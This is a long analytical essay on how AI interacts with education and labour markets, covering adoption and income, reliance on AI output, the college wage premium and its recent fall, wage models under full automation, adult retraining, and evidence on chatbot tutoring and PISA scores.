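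Researchers disagree about how well a country's income predicts its AI use. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more GDP per head has about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per head, and said that income explains the uneven spread of AI well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the same data by dividing the countries into three income groups of 38. The figure was 0.76 among poor countries, 0.63 among rich ones and only 0.44 among those in the middle, such as Brazil and Malaysia. Allowing for these differences widened the plausible range for the overall figure from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries can raise adoption now, without waiting to get richer, through education, English and good infrastructure.

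Strauss is right that one number leaves out a good deal, but the positive conclusion goes further than the estimates support. A flatter line means income is a poorer guide to differences among middle-income countries. Something else must account for those differences, but a regression on income cannot show whether it is schooling, language or the local popularity of programming.

National totals also don't show who within a country uses AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, combined Anthropic's data with wages and employment to see which occupations the time savings came from. Their index is zero when the value of AI use is spread across the pay scale in proportion to employment, and close to 1 when nearly all of it is at the top. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up fewer than 5 per cent of Tanzanian workers, so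 AI there is so far a tool for a small educated minority. The concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language, perhaps because models were trained on more text about how those countries' institutions work. Claude's users have included an unusually large number of programmers, so part of the fall may only reflect a wider range of people becoming Anthropic's customers.

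### Whether AI narrows the gap in skill

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers decide who gets the AI. *Mind the Gap* reviews eight studies that found productivity gains, and in seven of them less skilled or less experienced workers tended to gain more. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among weaker agents. Taxi drivers with AI route recommendations improved by 5 per cent on average. The exception among the eight studies, where less skilled workers did not tend to gain more, was a 2026 study of radiologists, who roughly doubled the number of scans they read each month.

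In these studies, "less skilled" means less skilled than other people in the same job. A new consultant may know less than a senior one, but both went to university. The results therefore suggest that AI can replace some experience, but provide much less evidence about whether it can replace schooling.

The experiments also give AI to everyone in the treated group, whereas in ordinary life people choose whether to use it. Suppose AI raises a graduate's output by 15 per cent and a non-graduate's by 20 per cent, but 60 per cent of graduates use it and only 35 per cent of non-graduates do. Average output then rises by 9 per cent among graduates and 7 per cent among non-graduates. AI would widen the gap between the two groups even though it narrowed the gap between the graduates and non-graduates who use it.

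In some settings AI does widen the gap between users. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Revenue rose by 15 per cent for those who had been doing well and fell by 10 per cent for those who had been struggling. The struggling entrepreneurs did not get noticeably worse advice. *Mind the Gap* reports that the researchers attributed the difference to which suggestions people chose to follow. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a customer-support agent's time, but following one can lose a shopkeeper a month's profit. This fits Rosenzweig's conclusion that schooling helps when mistakes are costly, although the Kenyan study grouped entrepreneurs by business performance, not education.

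Formal education does not guarantee good judgement about AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks that GPT-4 could handle, and those with access to it did 40 per cent better work. On a task chosen to be beyond the model, which combined figures with business judgement, access made their work worse. The consultants were highly educated and the work was close to their normal job, but many of them could not tell when a task was beyond the model.

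### Noticing errors, and learning to

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output when one could have found the mistake. The opposite error, rejecting correct output, wastes time and sometimes reduces accuracy. Good reliance avoids both errors, so how suspicious people are of AI is not a measure of it.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude made a finished product, such as a document or a working program, with 8,621 in which it did not. People who were getting a finished product gave fuller instructions but scrutinised the result less. They were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1). A neat layout may discourage questions. But some users will have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, and the log would not record those checks. The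 differences are modest, and the index does not break them down by education, so it does not show whether graduates check more than other people.

Practice seems to help a little. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer used it for higher-value tasks and got successful answers more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference in success rate at about 4 percentage points for the same kind of task, after controlling for model, purpose and country. Some of that difference will be because people who got poor results gave up before becoming experienced users.

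Several groups have tried short courses in AI literacy. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people act as a language model being trained. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for the 133 in a control group, a moderately large effect. They were also somewhat less inclined to think AI suitable for finding information. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive tutorials on language models raised people's ratings of their own literacy from 3.56 to 3.77. Their ratings before the tutorials were by far the best predictor of their ratings afterwards.

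The largest gains came from a longer course for students. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) surveyed their confidence before and after the course. On a five-point scale, confidence in detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) rose from 2.88 to 4.08. Only 26 students completed both surveys. Students would naturally feel more confident after weeks on the subject, and the ratings don't measure whether they caught more hallucinations.

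*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed small groups of adult trainees, the first drawn from the US Navy and community colleges. They did much better on quizzes about each unit after studying it, but their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not clearly improve. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Still, the results fit a familiar pattern in teaching, in which people learn a lesson but do not apply it to new problems.

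None of these results shows that training makes people rely on AI more sensibly. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained people the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and counting how often each group accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Suppose 90 answers out of 100 are right. Someone who accepts them all makes 10 errors. Someone made wary by a course might catch 8 of the 10 but also reject 20 right answers and redo that work by hand. That may be well worth it in a hospital but not when planning a holiday. A course might also raise confidence without raising skill, so that people check less because they believe they would notice a mistake. A school system that measured success by pupils' confidence would not detect this problem.

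### When the work gets harder to check

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that answer one request at a time. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, need less instruction, so they should reduce the advantage of people who write good prompts. An agent can ask what the user meant, or try an approach and start again if it fails. A shop owner who could never have described a database may soon be able to get one by explaining what the shop sells.

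Users will also lose the chance to guide and correct the work when an agent works alone for a day. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when a business's software sent it a single request. In ordinary conversations, the trend pointed to about 19 hours. The samples contain different tasks, but Anthropic thinks part of the reason is that people split the work into steps and corrected Claude along the way. An agent may be good enough not to need this help, but if it misunderstands the job at nine in the morning, the user will find out in the evening or not at all.

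Checking then accounts for much of the time a task takes. By Claude's estimates, the average task in the chat data would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with AI, a speed-up of about 12. If the user spends another hour checking the result, the speed-up falls to 2.5, but if checking takes only ten minutes, it stays above 7. Part of the return to education may therefore come from the ability to check quickly, though people who hand over all their work to AI may gradually lose that ability.

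Checking an AI's work quickly often depends on knowing the subject rather than knowing about AI. The owner of a small building firm whose AI agent prepares the tax return may have no idea how the model works, but will notice that it has claimed for a van the firm sold in March. Numeracy helps too, since a total that is ten times too large looks wrong to someone used to figures. Neither is enough for checking a program of 50,000 lines or an unfamiliar point of law, and a doctorate in history doesn't help either. General education can still help in these cases by teaching people to get an independent check before relying on the work, provided that an employer, a profession or another AI system can supply one.

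## Wages, jobs and retraining as AI takes over skilled work

Someone can use AI well and still earn less because of it. Pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. AI can make an accountant more productive while also letting people who aren't accountants do accounts. In the twentieth century, new technology mostly raised the demand for educated workers, which is the main reason people expect education to protect earnings. AI may be different, because it can do much of what graduates went to university to learn.

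### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the market for educated workers as a race between technology, which raises demand for them, and education, which raises their supply. The college wage premium rises when demand grows faster than supply. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, used this idea to explain a century of American wages.

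Let S be the number of graduates at work and U the number of other workers, with people who started college but didn't finish divided equally between the two. Together they produce

Q = [θ(aS)^ρ + (1 − θ)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the productivity of each group, and θ reflects how much of the work goes to graduates. The term ρ determines how easily one group can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 1.6, a 1 per cent fall in graduates' relative pay leads employers to use 1.6 per cent more graduates for each non-graduate. If employers pay each group what one more worker would add to output, then dividing graduates' pay by other workers' pay and taking logs gives

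log premium = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

D is the relative demand for graduates, also in logs. It rises when technology makes graduates more productive relative to other workers or gives them a larger share of the work.

Suppose σ is 1.6, demand for graduates grows by 3 per cent a year and their supply grows by 2 per cent. The premium then rises by (3 − 2)/1.6, or about 0.6 log points a year, which is roughly 0.6 per cent. If demand instead falls by 1 per cent a year while supply still grows by 2 per cent, the premium falls by about 1.9 log points a year.

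Autor and colleagues estimated σ at 1.62 for the United States. The log premium fell by 0.088 between 1939 and 1979, then rose from 0.400 to 0.674 by 2017. This means graduates earned 49 per cent more than workers with a high-school education in 1979 and 96 per cent more in 2017. Given the growth of supply, the equation gives the implied growth of demand.

| Period | Change in premium (log points a year) | Growth of relative supply | Implied growth of relative demand |
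|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1979 | −0.2 | 3.1% a year | 2.7% a year |
| 1979–2017 | +0.7 | 2.1% a year | 3.3% a year |

Demand for graduates grew a little faster, but the larger change was that their supply grew more slowly. This differs from the popular story that computers suddenly made graduates much more valuable. Autor and colleagues attributed 62 per cent of the turnaround to supply. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, extended the record and raised this share to about three-quarters. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born in 1993 had only 1.1 more years than those born in 1951.

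A degree protects its holder by moving them into the better-paid group. Mass education also protects workers without degrees, because it makes them scarcer and graduates more common. After about 1910, when American towns opened high schools on a large scale, the pay advantage of high school graduates shrank for half a century. A shrinking pay advantage can therefore be a sign that education is spreading the benefits of growth, but it is bad for graduates if the cause is that employers want fewer of them.

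The equation leaves out unions, minimum wages and wage controls, which probably explain much of the sharp fall in the premium during the 1940s. Katz also reports that the premium has been flat since 2015, although the equation predicts that it should have kept rising. He lists remote work, tight labour markets, inflation and AI among the possible reasons. The rising return to schooling accounted for 75 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Most of the recent growth has been among graduates, so a degree is a less reliable route to high pay than the average premium suggests.

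Some economists think σ is much higher than 1.62. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) points out that both the number of graduates and their relative pay have risen a great deal since 1963. With σ at 1.5, this could only have happened if graduates had become 48 times as productive relative to everyone else. American output would then be about six times what it is, unless non-graduates had become 85 per cent less productive. With σ at 5, graduates' relative productivity only had to double, and nearly all of that increase came before 2000.

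If graduates went from a third of the workforce to two-thirds, their relative pay would fall by 60 per cent with σ at 1.5 and by 24 per cent with σ at 5. With a high σ, governments cannot narrow the pay gap much by sending more people to university, but new graduates also lower the pay of existing ones only slightly. If demand fell by 1 per cent a year while supply grew by 2 per cent, the premium would drop by 0.6 log points a year with a high σ, compared with 1.9 with a low one.

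### Learning new technologies first

The race model assumes that technology favours graduates. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) explain why, with an argument similar to the one Bartel and Lichtenberg made about factories. In their model, graduates learn each new technology first and lose their advantage as it becomes standard, so the skill premium depends on how much of the technology in use is new.

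Faster invention raises the wage premium for graduates only for a time. Suppose inventors produce 25 technologies a year, each stays in use for fifty years, and graduates have an advantage with it for the first ten. Then 250 of the 1,250 technologies in use are new, or 20 per cent. If the pace doubles to 50 a year and stays there, after ten years 500 of 1,500 are new, or 33 per cent, and employers compete for graduates. After fifty years 500 of 2,500 are new, which is 20 per cent again. Output is permanently higher, but the premium has returned to its original level. It would stay high only if invention kept accelerating.

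Hassan and colleagues traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. According to *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 57 per cent of the jobs that involve a technology require a degree when it first appears, but only 34 per cent do eighty years later. The number of new technologies was between 25 and 30 a year before 1970, reached nearly 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. With these figures, the researchers' model produces a 32 per cent rise in the wage premium for skilled workers between 1980 and 2010, followed by a levelling off. It also accounts for the premium rising first among young workers and in big cities, where new technology arrives earliest.

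However, the model explains only part of the demand for graduates. In an earlier draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025) attributed about a quarter of the growth in demand since 1980 to the pace of invention. The rest was a residual, the amount needed to make the model match the wages.

Separate research on job titles supports the idea that new work pays well while few people know how to do it. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues studied occupations new to the American census. According to NBER, workers in jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned 4.7 log points (about 4.8 percent) more than similar workers in older jobs, whereas jobs introduced in the 1970s paid slightly less.

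If AI leads to a burst of new technologies, the graduate wage premium should rise for a time, provided graduates are still the first to learn them. But a technology that can teach people how to use it might be standard almost from the start, in which case faster invention would not raise the premium. The model also treats learning to use a technology as the only relevant skill, and doesn't account for technology that does the graduate's job.

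### The fall in the premium since 2022

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín calculate that the college wage premium fell from 0.626 log points in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. Graduates went from earning about 87 per cent more than other workers to about 78 per cent more. By the standard accounting, relative demand for graduates has fallen for several years in a row, for the first time in a series that begins in 1914.

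The premium dropped by about 1.3 log points a year. With σ at 1.62, supply must have outgrown demand by about 2.1 per cent a year, so demand was falling unless supply grew at least that fast. The implied gap grows with σ, and with σ at 5 it is more than 6 per cent a year, which would be a very abrupt turn. That is some reason to suspect that part of the fall in the premium came from something the equation omits, such as the tight market for low-paid workers after the pandemic.

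To estimate how much AI contributed to the fall in the graduate wage premium, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín compared wage growth in occupations with different AI exposure. By 2026, full exposure was associated with wages about 8.6 log points lower than no exposure. Graduates are more likely to work in exposed occupations. Multiplying the wage effect by the difference in exposure between graduates and other workers gives 1.4 of the 5.1 log point fall in the premium, or roughly 28 per cent. These figures imply that graduates' jobs are on average about 17 percentage points more exposed.

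This method does not establish that AI caused even the 28 per cent. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which also differ from others in how easily people can do them from home and how badly rising interest rates affect them. The calculation would also miss any effect that AI had on all occupations equally. The blogger who reprinted the abstract doubts that AI caused the change, but gives no reasons.

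The figures fit poorly with the theory that faster invention favours graduates, but they don't refute it. Hassan and colleagues expected the premium to drift down as the technologies of the 1980s and 1990s became standard. Their earlier draft projected that it would fall halfway back to its old level by 2080 if the pace of invention stayed the same, or roughly 0.2 log points a year. The actual fall has been about six times as fast. Something else must be pushing the premium down, and if AI is creating new work for graduates, the effect is not yet large enough to offset it. Four years is a short test, though, because in their data a technology's effect on the labour market peaks 35 years after it appears.

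### Schooling, experience and first jobs

The premium compares graduates in one set of jobs with non-graduates in another. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the value of schooling because it compares people with more and less schooling in the same occupations. It measures how much an extra year of schooling added to pay in the quarter of American occupations most exposed to AI and in the quarter least exposed, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

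In the exposed occupations, the return to a year of schooling had been 7.5 log points, and it fell by 0.55 points relative to the change in other occupations. Four years of university would therefore add about 28 log points to pay instead of 30, a small loss so far. The return to an additional year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people with three years of experience and fell by 0.12 points for those with 25 years.

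Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge that people can write down from knowledge they get by practice. Schools mostly teach the first, and AI now supplies it cheaply. A caseworker's sense of which clients need a second visit is harder to copy, and may be worth more when the paperwork takes no time. Older workers lose because some of their experience is in routines that AI has made obsolete. The timing supports the explanation, since the returns moved in parallel before the release and the researchers found no such break at the start of the pandemic. However, they didn't measure either kind of knowledge directly, and the people who stay in an exposed occupation may differ from those who leave.

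The researchers who reported the fall in the premium also studied wages in industries such as finance, law and software. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that by 2025 median wages in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to those in barely exposed ones. Starting wages had fallen by more, and junior staff lost more than senior staff. The results held after allowing for remote work and for how different industries react to interest rates. Employment did not change detectably, but workers in exposed occupations moved to other employers less often. This suggests that they had fewer good offers, which would make it harder to ask for a raise, whatever their education.

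Payroll records show nearly the opposite pattern, with jobs changing more than pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, report no general loss of jobs to AI in the United States. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in highly exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. They report this as a relative shortfall of 19 per cent, which arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and base pay hardly changed.

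Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. Still, government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries and states. Interest rates might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

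By contrast, an analysis by the job site Indeed found that advertised pay had risen faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others since ChatGPT appeared. According to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, the difference was 5.7 per cent, or 2.4 per cent when comparing the same job titles at the same level of seniority. Employers may be advertising for people who can supervise AI while paying less to those who do the work it can do, but the two studies' data are too different to be sure. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates. The economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet of meaningful wage effects on particular groups, though Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) also quotes him as saying that evidence of an effect on entry-level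 jobs is mounting.

The loss of first jobs is probably the best supported of these findings and the most worrying for education. Even if practical experience is now worth more, new graduates can only get it if someone hires them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms which automate junior work also stop training the people who could later have checked the machines' output. No single firm has much reason to keep training juniors, because rivals can hire them away afterward.

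A degree still gives people a large advantage in the job market. Graduates have an unemployment rate of 2.7 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for people with only a high-school diploma, according to Entrepreneur's *For the First Time in Decades*. The evidence so far suggests that this advantage is shrinking somewhat and that graduates are having more trouble starting a career.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

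Every estimate so far concerns AI that does only part of a graduate's work. The extreme case is AGI that can also do physical work by controlling machines. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would determine wages in an economy with such AGI.

A machine needs a certain amount of computing to do each kind of work that a person does. Suppose an employer can rent enough computing to replace an engineer for $30,000 a year. The employer won't pay an engineer $40,000. But if engineers were available at $20,000, employers would hire them and put the computing to other uses, bidding up engineers' pay toward $30,000. Wages therefore settle at the value of the computing that a person saves, which stays above zero because computing is never free.

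Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy cannot keep growing without, from supplementary work, which people value but which need not expand. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while live music and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of workers would otherwise limit the rest of the economy. People may still do some of it alongside the machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost, because employers would automate it if it paid more.

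Labour's share of income can then be no larger than H/(C + H), where H is the computing it would take to replace all human work and C is the computing the economy has. If C is 99 times H, the limit is 1 per cent. If better schooling doubled the value of everybody's work, the limit would rise to 2/101, or about 2 per cent, but it would fall back to 2/200, or 1 per cent, when computing next doubled.

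Schooling can raise H only by moving people into work that takes machines more computing. Since every kind of work takes a finite amount of computing, H has a ceiling for a given population, while C can keep growing. More education can therefore slow the fall in labour's share but cannot reverse it for long. Schools would also have to choose what to teach by how much computing it takes machines, which may have little to do with how difficult pupils find it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) notes that adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computing, whereas walking over rough ground takes a great deal.

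This limit may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, and puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But computing capacity would need to double only about 16 times to close an 80,000-fold gap, and machines need far less computing than a brain does for many tasks. Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Black Enterprise. The share was falling long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole reason.

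Workers might still earn a good living from a small share of a very large income. Restrepo proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and earn what they did before, so competition cannot leave workers as a whole with less. But this argument fails if they also need land or energy, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for those resources. Some workers would also lose income even if total wages rose. If better algorithms suddenly made a whole occupation automatable, its members would immediately lose the extra pay they earned because only they could do the work.

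Korinek and Suh are gloomier. They also begin with tasks of differing difficulty for machines, and assume that machines master steadily harder ones. As automation spreads, it first raises wages by making the economy more productive and then lowers them by replacing people. Investment raises wages, since more machines make the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. In their simulations, this happens after 20 years in one case and after five in another. In a third case, AI automates office work quickly but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

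The two accounts differ largely because they start from different economies. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that had no computing at all, so workers had no benefit from machines to lose. In Korinek and Suh's economy, workers earn high wages before AGI because they are scarce relative to capital, and they lose that advantage when capital can do all the work itself. Workers in rich countries today are closer to those in Korinek and Suh's economy.

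Education would matter most in the period before full automation, when some work still needs people. Even then, it might not help most workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while the majority loses. Catalini and colleagues expect pay to go to people who can check what machines produce and accept liability for it, not simply to those with the most formal education. Good schooling would still be useful, but a licensed surveyor with insurance might earn more than someone with a doctorate.

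Korinek and Suh also consider societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do them. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but with growing losses of output. Restrepo suggests a universal income paid for by the owners of computing, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. None of these policies works through schooling, and it is a political question whether people could get them adopted after their work had lost its value.

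### Retraining adults

Short of that limit, people who lose work to AI can move into work that AI does less well. School reform would come too late for most of them, so they would have to retrain as adults.

Government retraining has a mixed reputation. Brookings notes that many people regard the American Job Training Partnership Act, which Congress replaced in 1998, as a failure. The best results come from programmes that prepare people for jobs in one sector, such as health care or information technology. These programmes screen applicants, teach the trade and general working habits, and help with practical problems such as childcare. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews trials that gave places to applicants at random, which allows a fair comparison with those who missed out. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent after training. J-PAL's *Sectoral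 Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* reports that the gains lasted in the trials that followed people for longer.

Most of the gain came from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, and less from getting more people into work. Katz and colleagues think it mattered that the skills were transferable and that trainees could prove they had them. Employers have little reason to pay for such training, because a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards, so public money funds training that firms would not provide.

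These trials provide little evidence about what would happen if AI displaced millions of people at once. The trainees were low-paid workers whom staff had judged likely to benefit, and the programmes were small enough for local employers to hire everyone who finished. A trainee who gets a good job may take it from another applicant, which these trials would not detect. Training ten thousand medical technicians in a large city might also lower their pay, although training a hundred would not.

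In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million periods of training in the main American retraining scheme between 2012 and 2024. They compared the trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses in skills that complement AI.

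In an earlier version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that the earnings gain from training was 29 per cent smaller for exposed workers who targeted AI-intensive occupations than for those who took more general training. They also found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of staff. Some of the $3,000 may therefore reflect a strong job market, and trainees in a recession caused by AI could gain less.

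The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the most common exposed occupations among the workers in this study were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. For a cashier, $12,000 more a year is a large improvement, but a software developer who lost a $150,000 job could complete the same course, get the same new job and still be far worse off. There is hardly any good evidence on retraining displaced professionals, because until recently few of them needed it.

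If retraining helps people mainly by moving them into jobs less exposed to AI, the benefit depends on those jobs being available. The race model applies to these occupations too. When many displaced office workers train as care assistants or electricians, the supply of both rises, which puts downward pressure on pay in those jobs unless demand also grows.

### General and vocational education over a working life

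Whether an adult can retrain may depend on the schooling they had at 17. Vocational courses teach a particular trade, while general courses teach subjects such as mathematics and languages that prepare people for further learning. Hanushek, Woessmann, Guido Schwerdt and Lei Zhang compared the two in 2017 using data on workers in 11 countries. Pupils who take vocational courses differ from those who take general ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. The researchers instead looked at how the difference in employment changed with age.

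When young, people with vocational education were more likely to have a job than those with general education, but the gap shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany and Denmark. This is probably because a trade learned at 17 gradually goes out of date, and people with general schooling find it easier to learn another. The explanation applies Schultz's argument about coping with change to a whole career. The comparison assumes that the kinds of people who choose each type of education have not changed much between generations, which is hard to check over forty years.

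If AI makes skills go out of date faster, vocational training should lose its advantage earlier in life, which would favour broad education over early specialisation. But the data come from the 1990s, when machines were mostly replacing manual and routine work and people with general schooling could move into office jobs. AI is now doing office work, and the workers least exposed to AI in Hyman and colleagues' study were movers, truck drivers and packagers. In 2026, Americans aged 22 to 34 without a degree had some of their lowest unemployment rates in decades, partly because the skilled trades were short of workers, according to Entrepreneur.

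A 17-year-old who starts an electrician's apprenticeship in 2026 may well earn more in 2032 than a classmate who studies business. Both will probably want to work until the 2070s, and nobody knows whether robots will be wiring houses by then. An apprenticeship that also taught mathematics and writing to a good standard would give the electrician a better chance of changing trade at 45. But it would leave less time for work on site at 18, and the evidence suggests that job-specific training pays best at that age.

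## What AI does to learning itself

Adopting AI quickly, using it carefully and retraining successfully all depend on schools that can teach people to read, calculate and reason. In rich countries, school results were falling before pupils had chatbots. The OECD published its latest PISA results in September 2026, after testing more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. Between 2015 and 2025, the average score in OECD countries fell from 489 to 461 in reading and from 485 to 463 in mathematics, and fell much less in science. The OECD equates the fall in reading to about a year and a half of learning, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*.

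One in five pupils in OECD countries now falls below the basic level in all three subjects, up from 16 per cent in 2022. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, writes in a foreword to the results that such pupils struggle to understand simple texts or relate a quantity to its price. Pupils from wealthy families lost the most ground in reading. The decline was worst in evaluating information and connecting several sources, skills people also need to check an AI's answer.

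Chatbots cannot have started the fall in reading scores, since ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, but they may have added to it. The OECD average in reading was 476 in 2022, so about half of the ten-year fall came in the next three years. But the same pupils had also missed school during the pandemic, and Schleicher suspects that they read less for pleasure and skim more on their phones.

### Chatbot use and test scores

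Forty-six per cent of pupils in OECD countries use chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The OECD chapter *Student school life and beyond* compares users' science scores with those of non-users from similar families. Pupils who never used chatbots to summarise texts, research topics or draft assignments tended to score higher than those who did. But pupils who said they used chatbots weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users, while those who did so daily or occasionally scored lower.

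About six in ten pupils said their teachers had asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Frequent AI users who had done this scored better than frequent users who had not, and slightly better than non-users. These differences alone do not show that schools can make AI use beneficial by teaching pupils to check it.

PISA cannot establish whether using or studying AI affects pupils' scores, because it questions and tests each pupil only once. Weak reading may lead pupils to use chatbots, since those who find a text difficult have more reason to ask for a summary. Good schools may set more exercises on AI and also teach science better. Richer pupils reported more of these exercises, and the OECD notes in a footnote that pupils who had done them did not score higher on average after it allowed for family background. Pupils who had practised judging online information in general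 did score higher. There is no clear pattern between countries either. Pupils use AI more for schoolwork in Singapore and Korea than in Estonia and Japan, yet all four countries are among the strongest performers.

### A tutor or an answer machine

A good tutor notices what a pupil has misunderstood, explains it again at the right level and sets a problem that is just hard enough. Few school systems can afford one for every child. A chatbot can do much of this at any hour for almost nothing, but it will also write the essay if the pupil asks. People remember material better when they have had to recall it or work it out, so a pupil who hands in a chatbot's answer skips the work that would have helped them learn.

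*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combines both effects in one model. In the model, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge, and writing also produces an essay that earns a mark. AI makes each hour of research more productive when the student uses it as a tutor. If AI writes the essay instead, the mark no longer depends on the student's work, so the student puts less effort into both activities.

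Whether a student writes her own essay or hands it over to a chatbot depends partly on how much she values what she would learn by writing it. Suppose that if she writes it herself, the mark is worth 60 to her, the effort takes away 30, and what she learns adds L, for a total of 30 + L. If she uses a chatbot, the mark is worth 70 and the effort takes away only 10, but she learns a quarter as much, for a total of 60 + L/4. She writes the essay herself only if L is more than 40. If a better chatbot raises the value of the mark to 85, L has to be more than 60. A closed-book exam gives her more reason to write it herself, because it makes her marks depend on what she knows and so increases L.

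As AI improves, it gets better both at tutoring students and at giving them answers. Which has the larger effect on learning depends on how students use it, and only trials that later test students without AI can measure this.

### Trials in which students learned more

Researchers usually report the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. That is a large gain for education. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials in which the median effect was 0.10, and another review that puts the average gain from human tutoring at 0.29.

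*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. First-year senior pupils, typically aged 15, attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt from the teacher telling the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Teachers walked round the room to keep pupils on task.

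The researchers chose participants by lottery. Those who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final pen-and-paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered much that the sessions had not.

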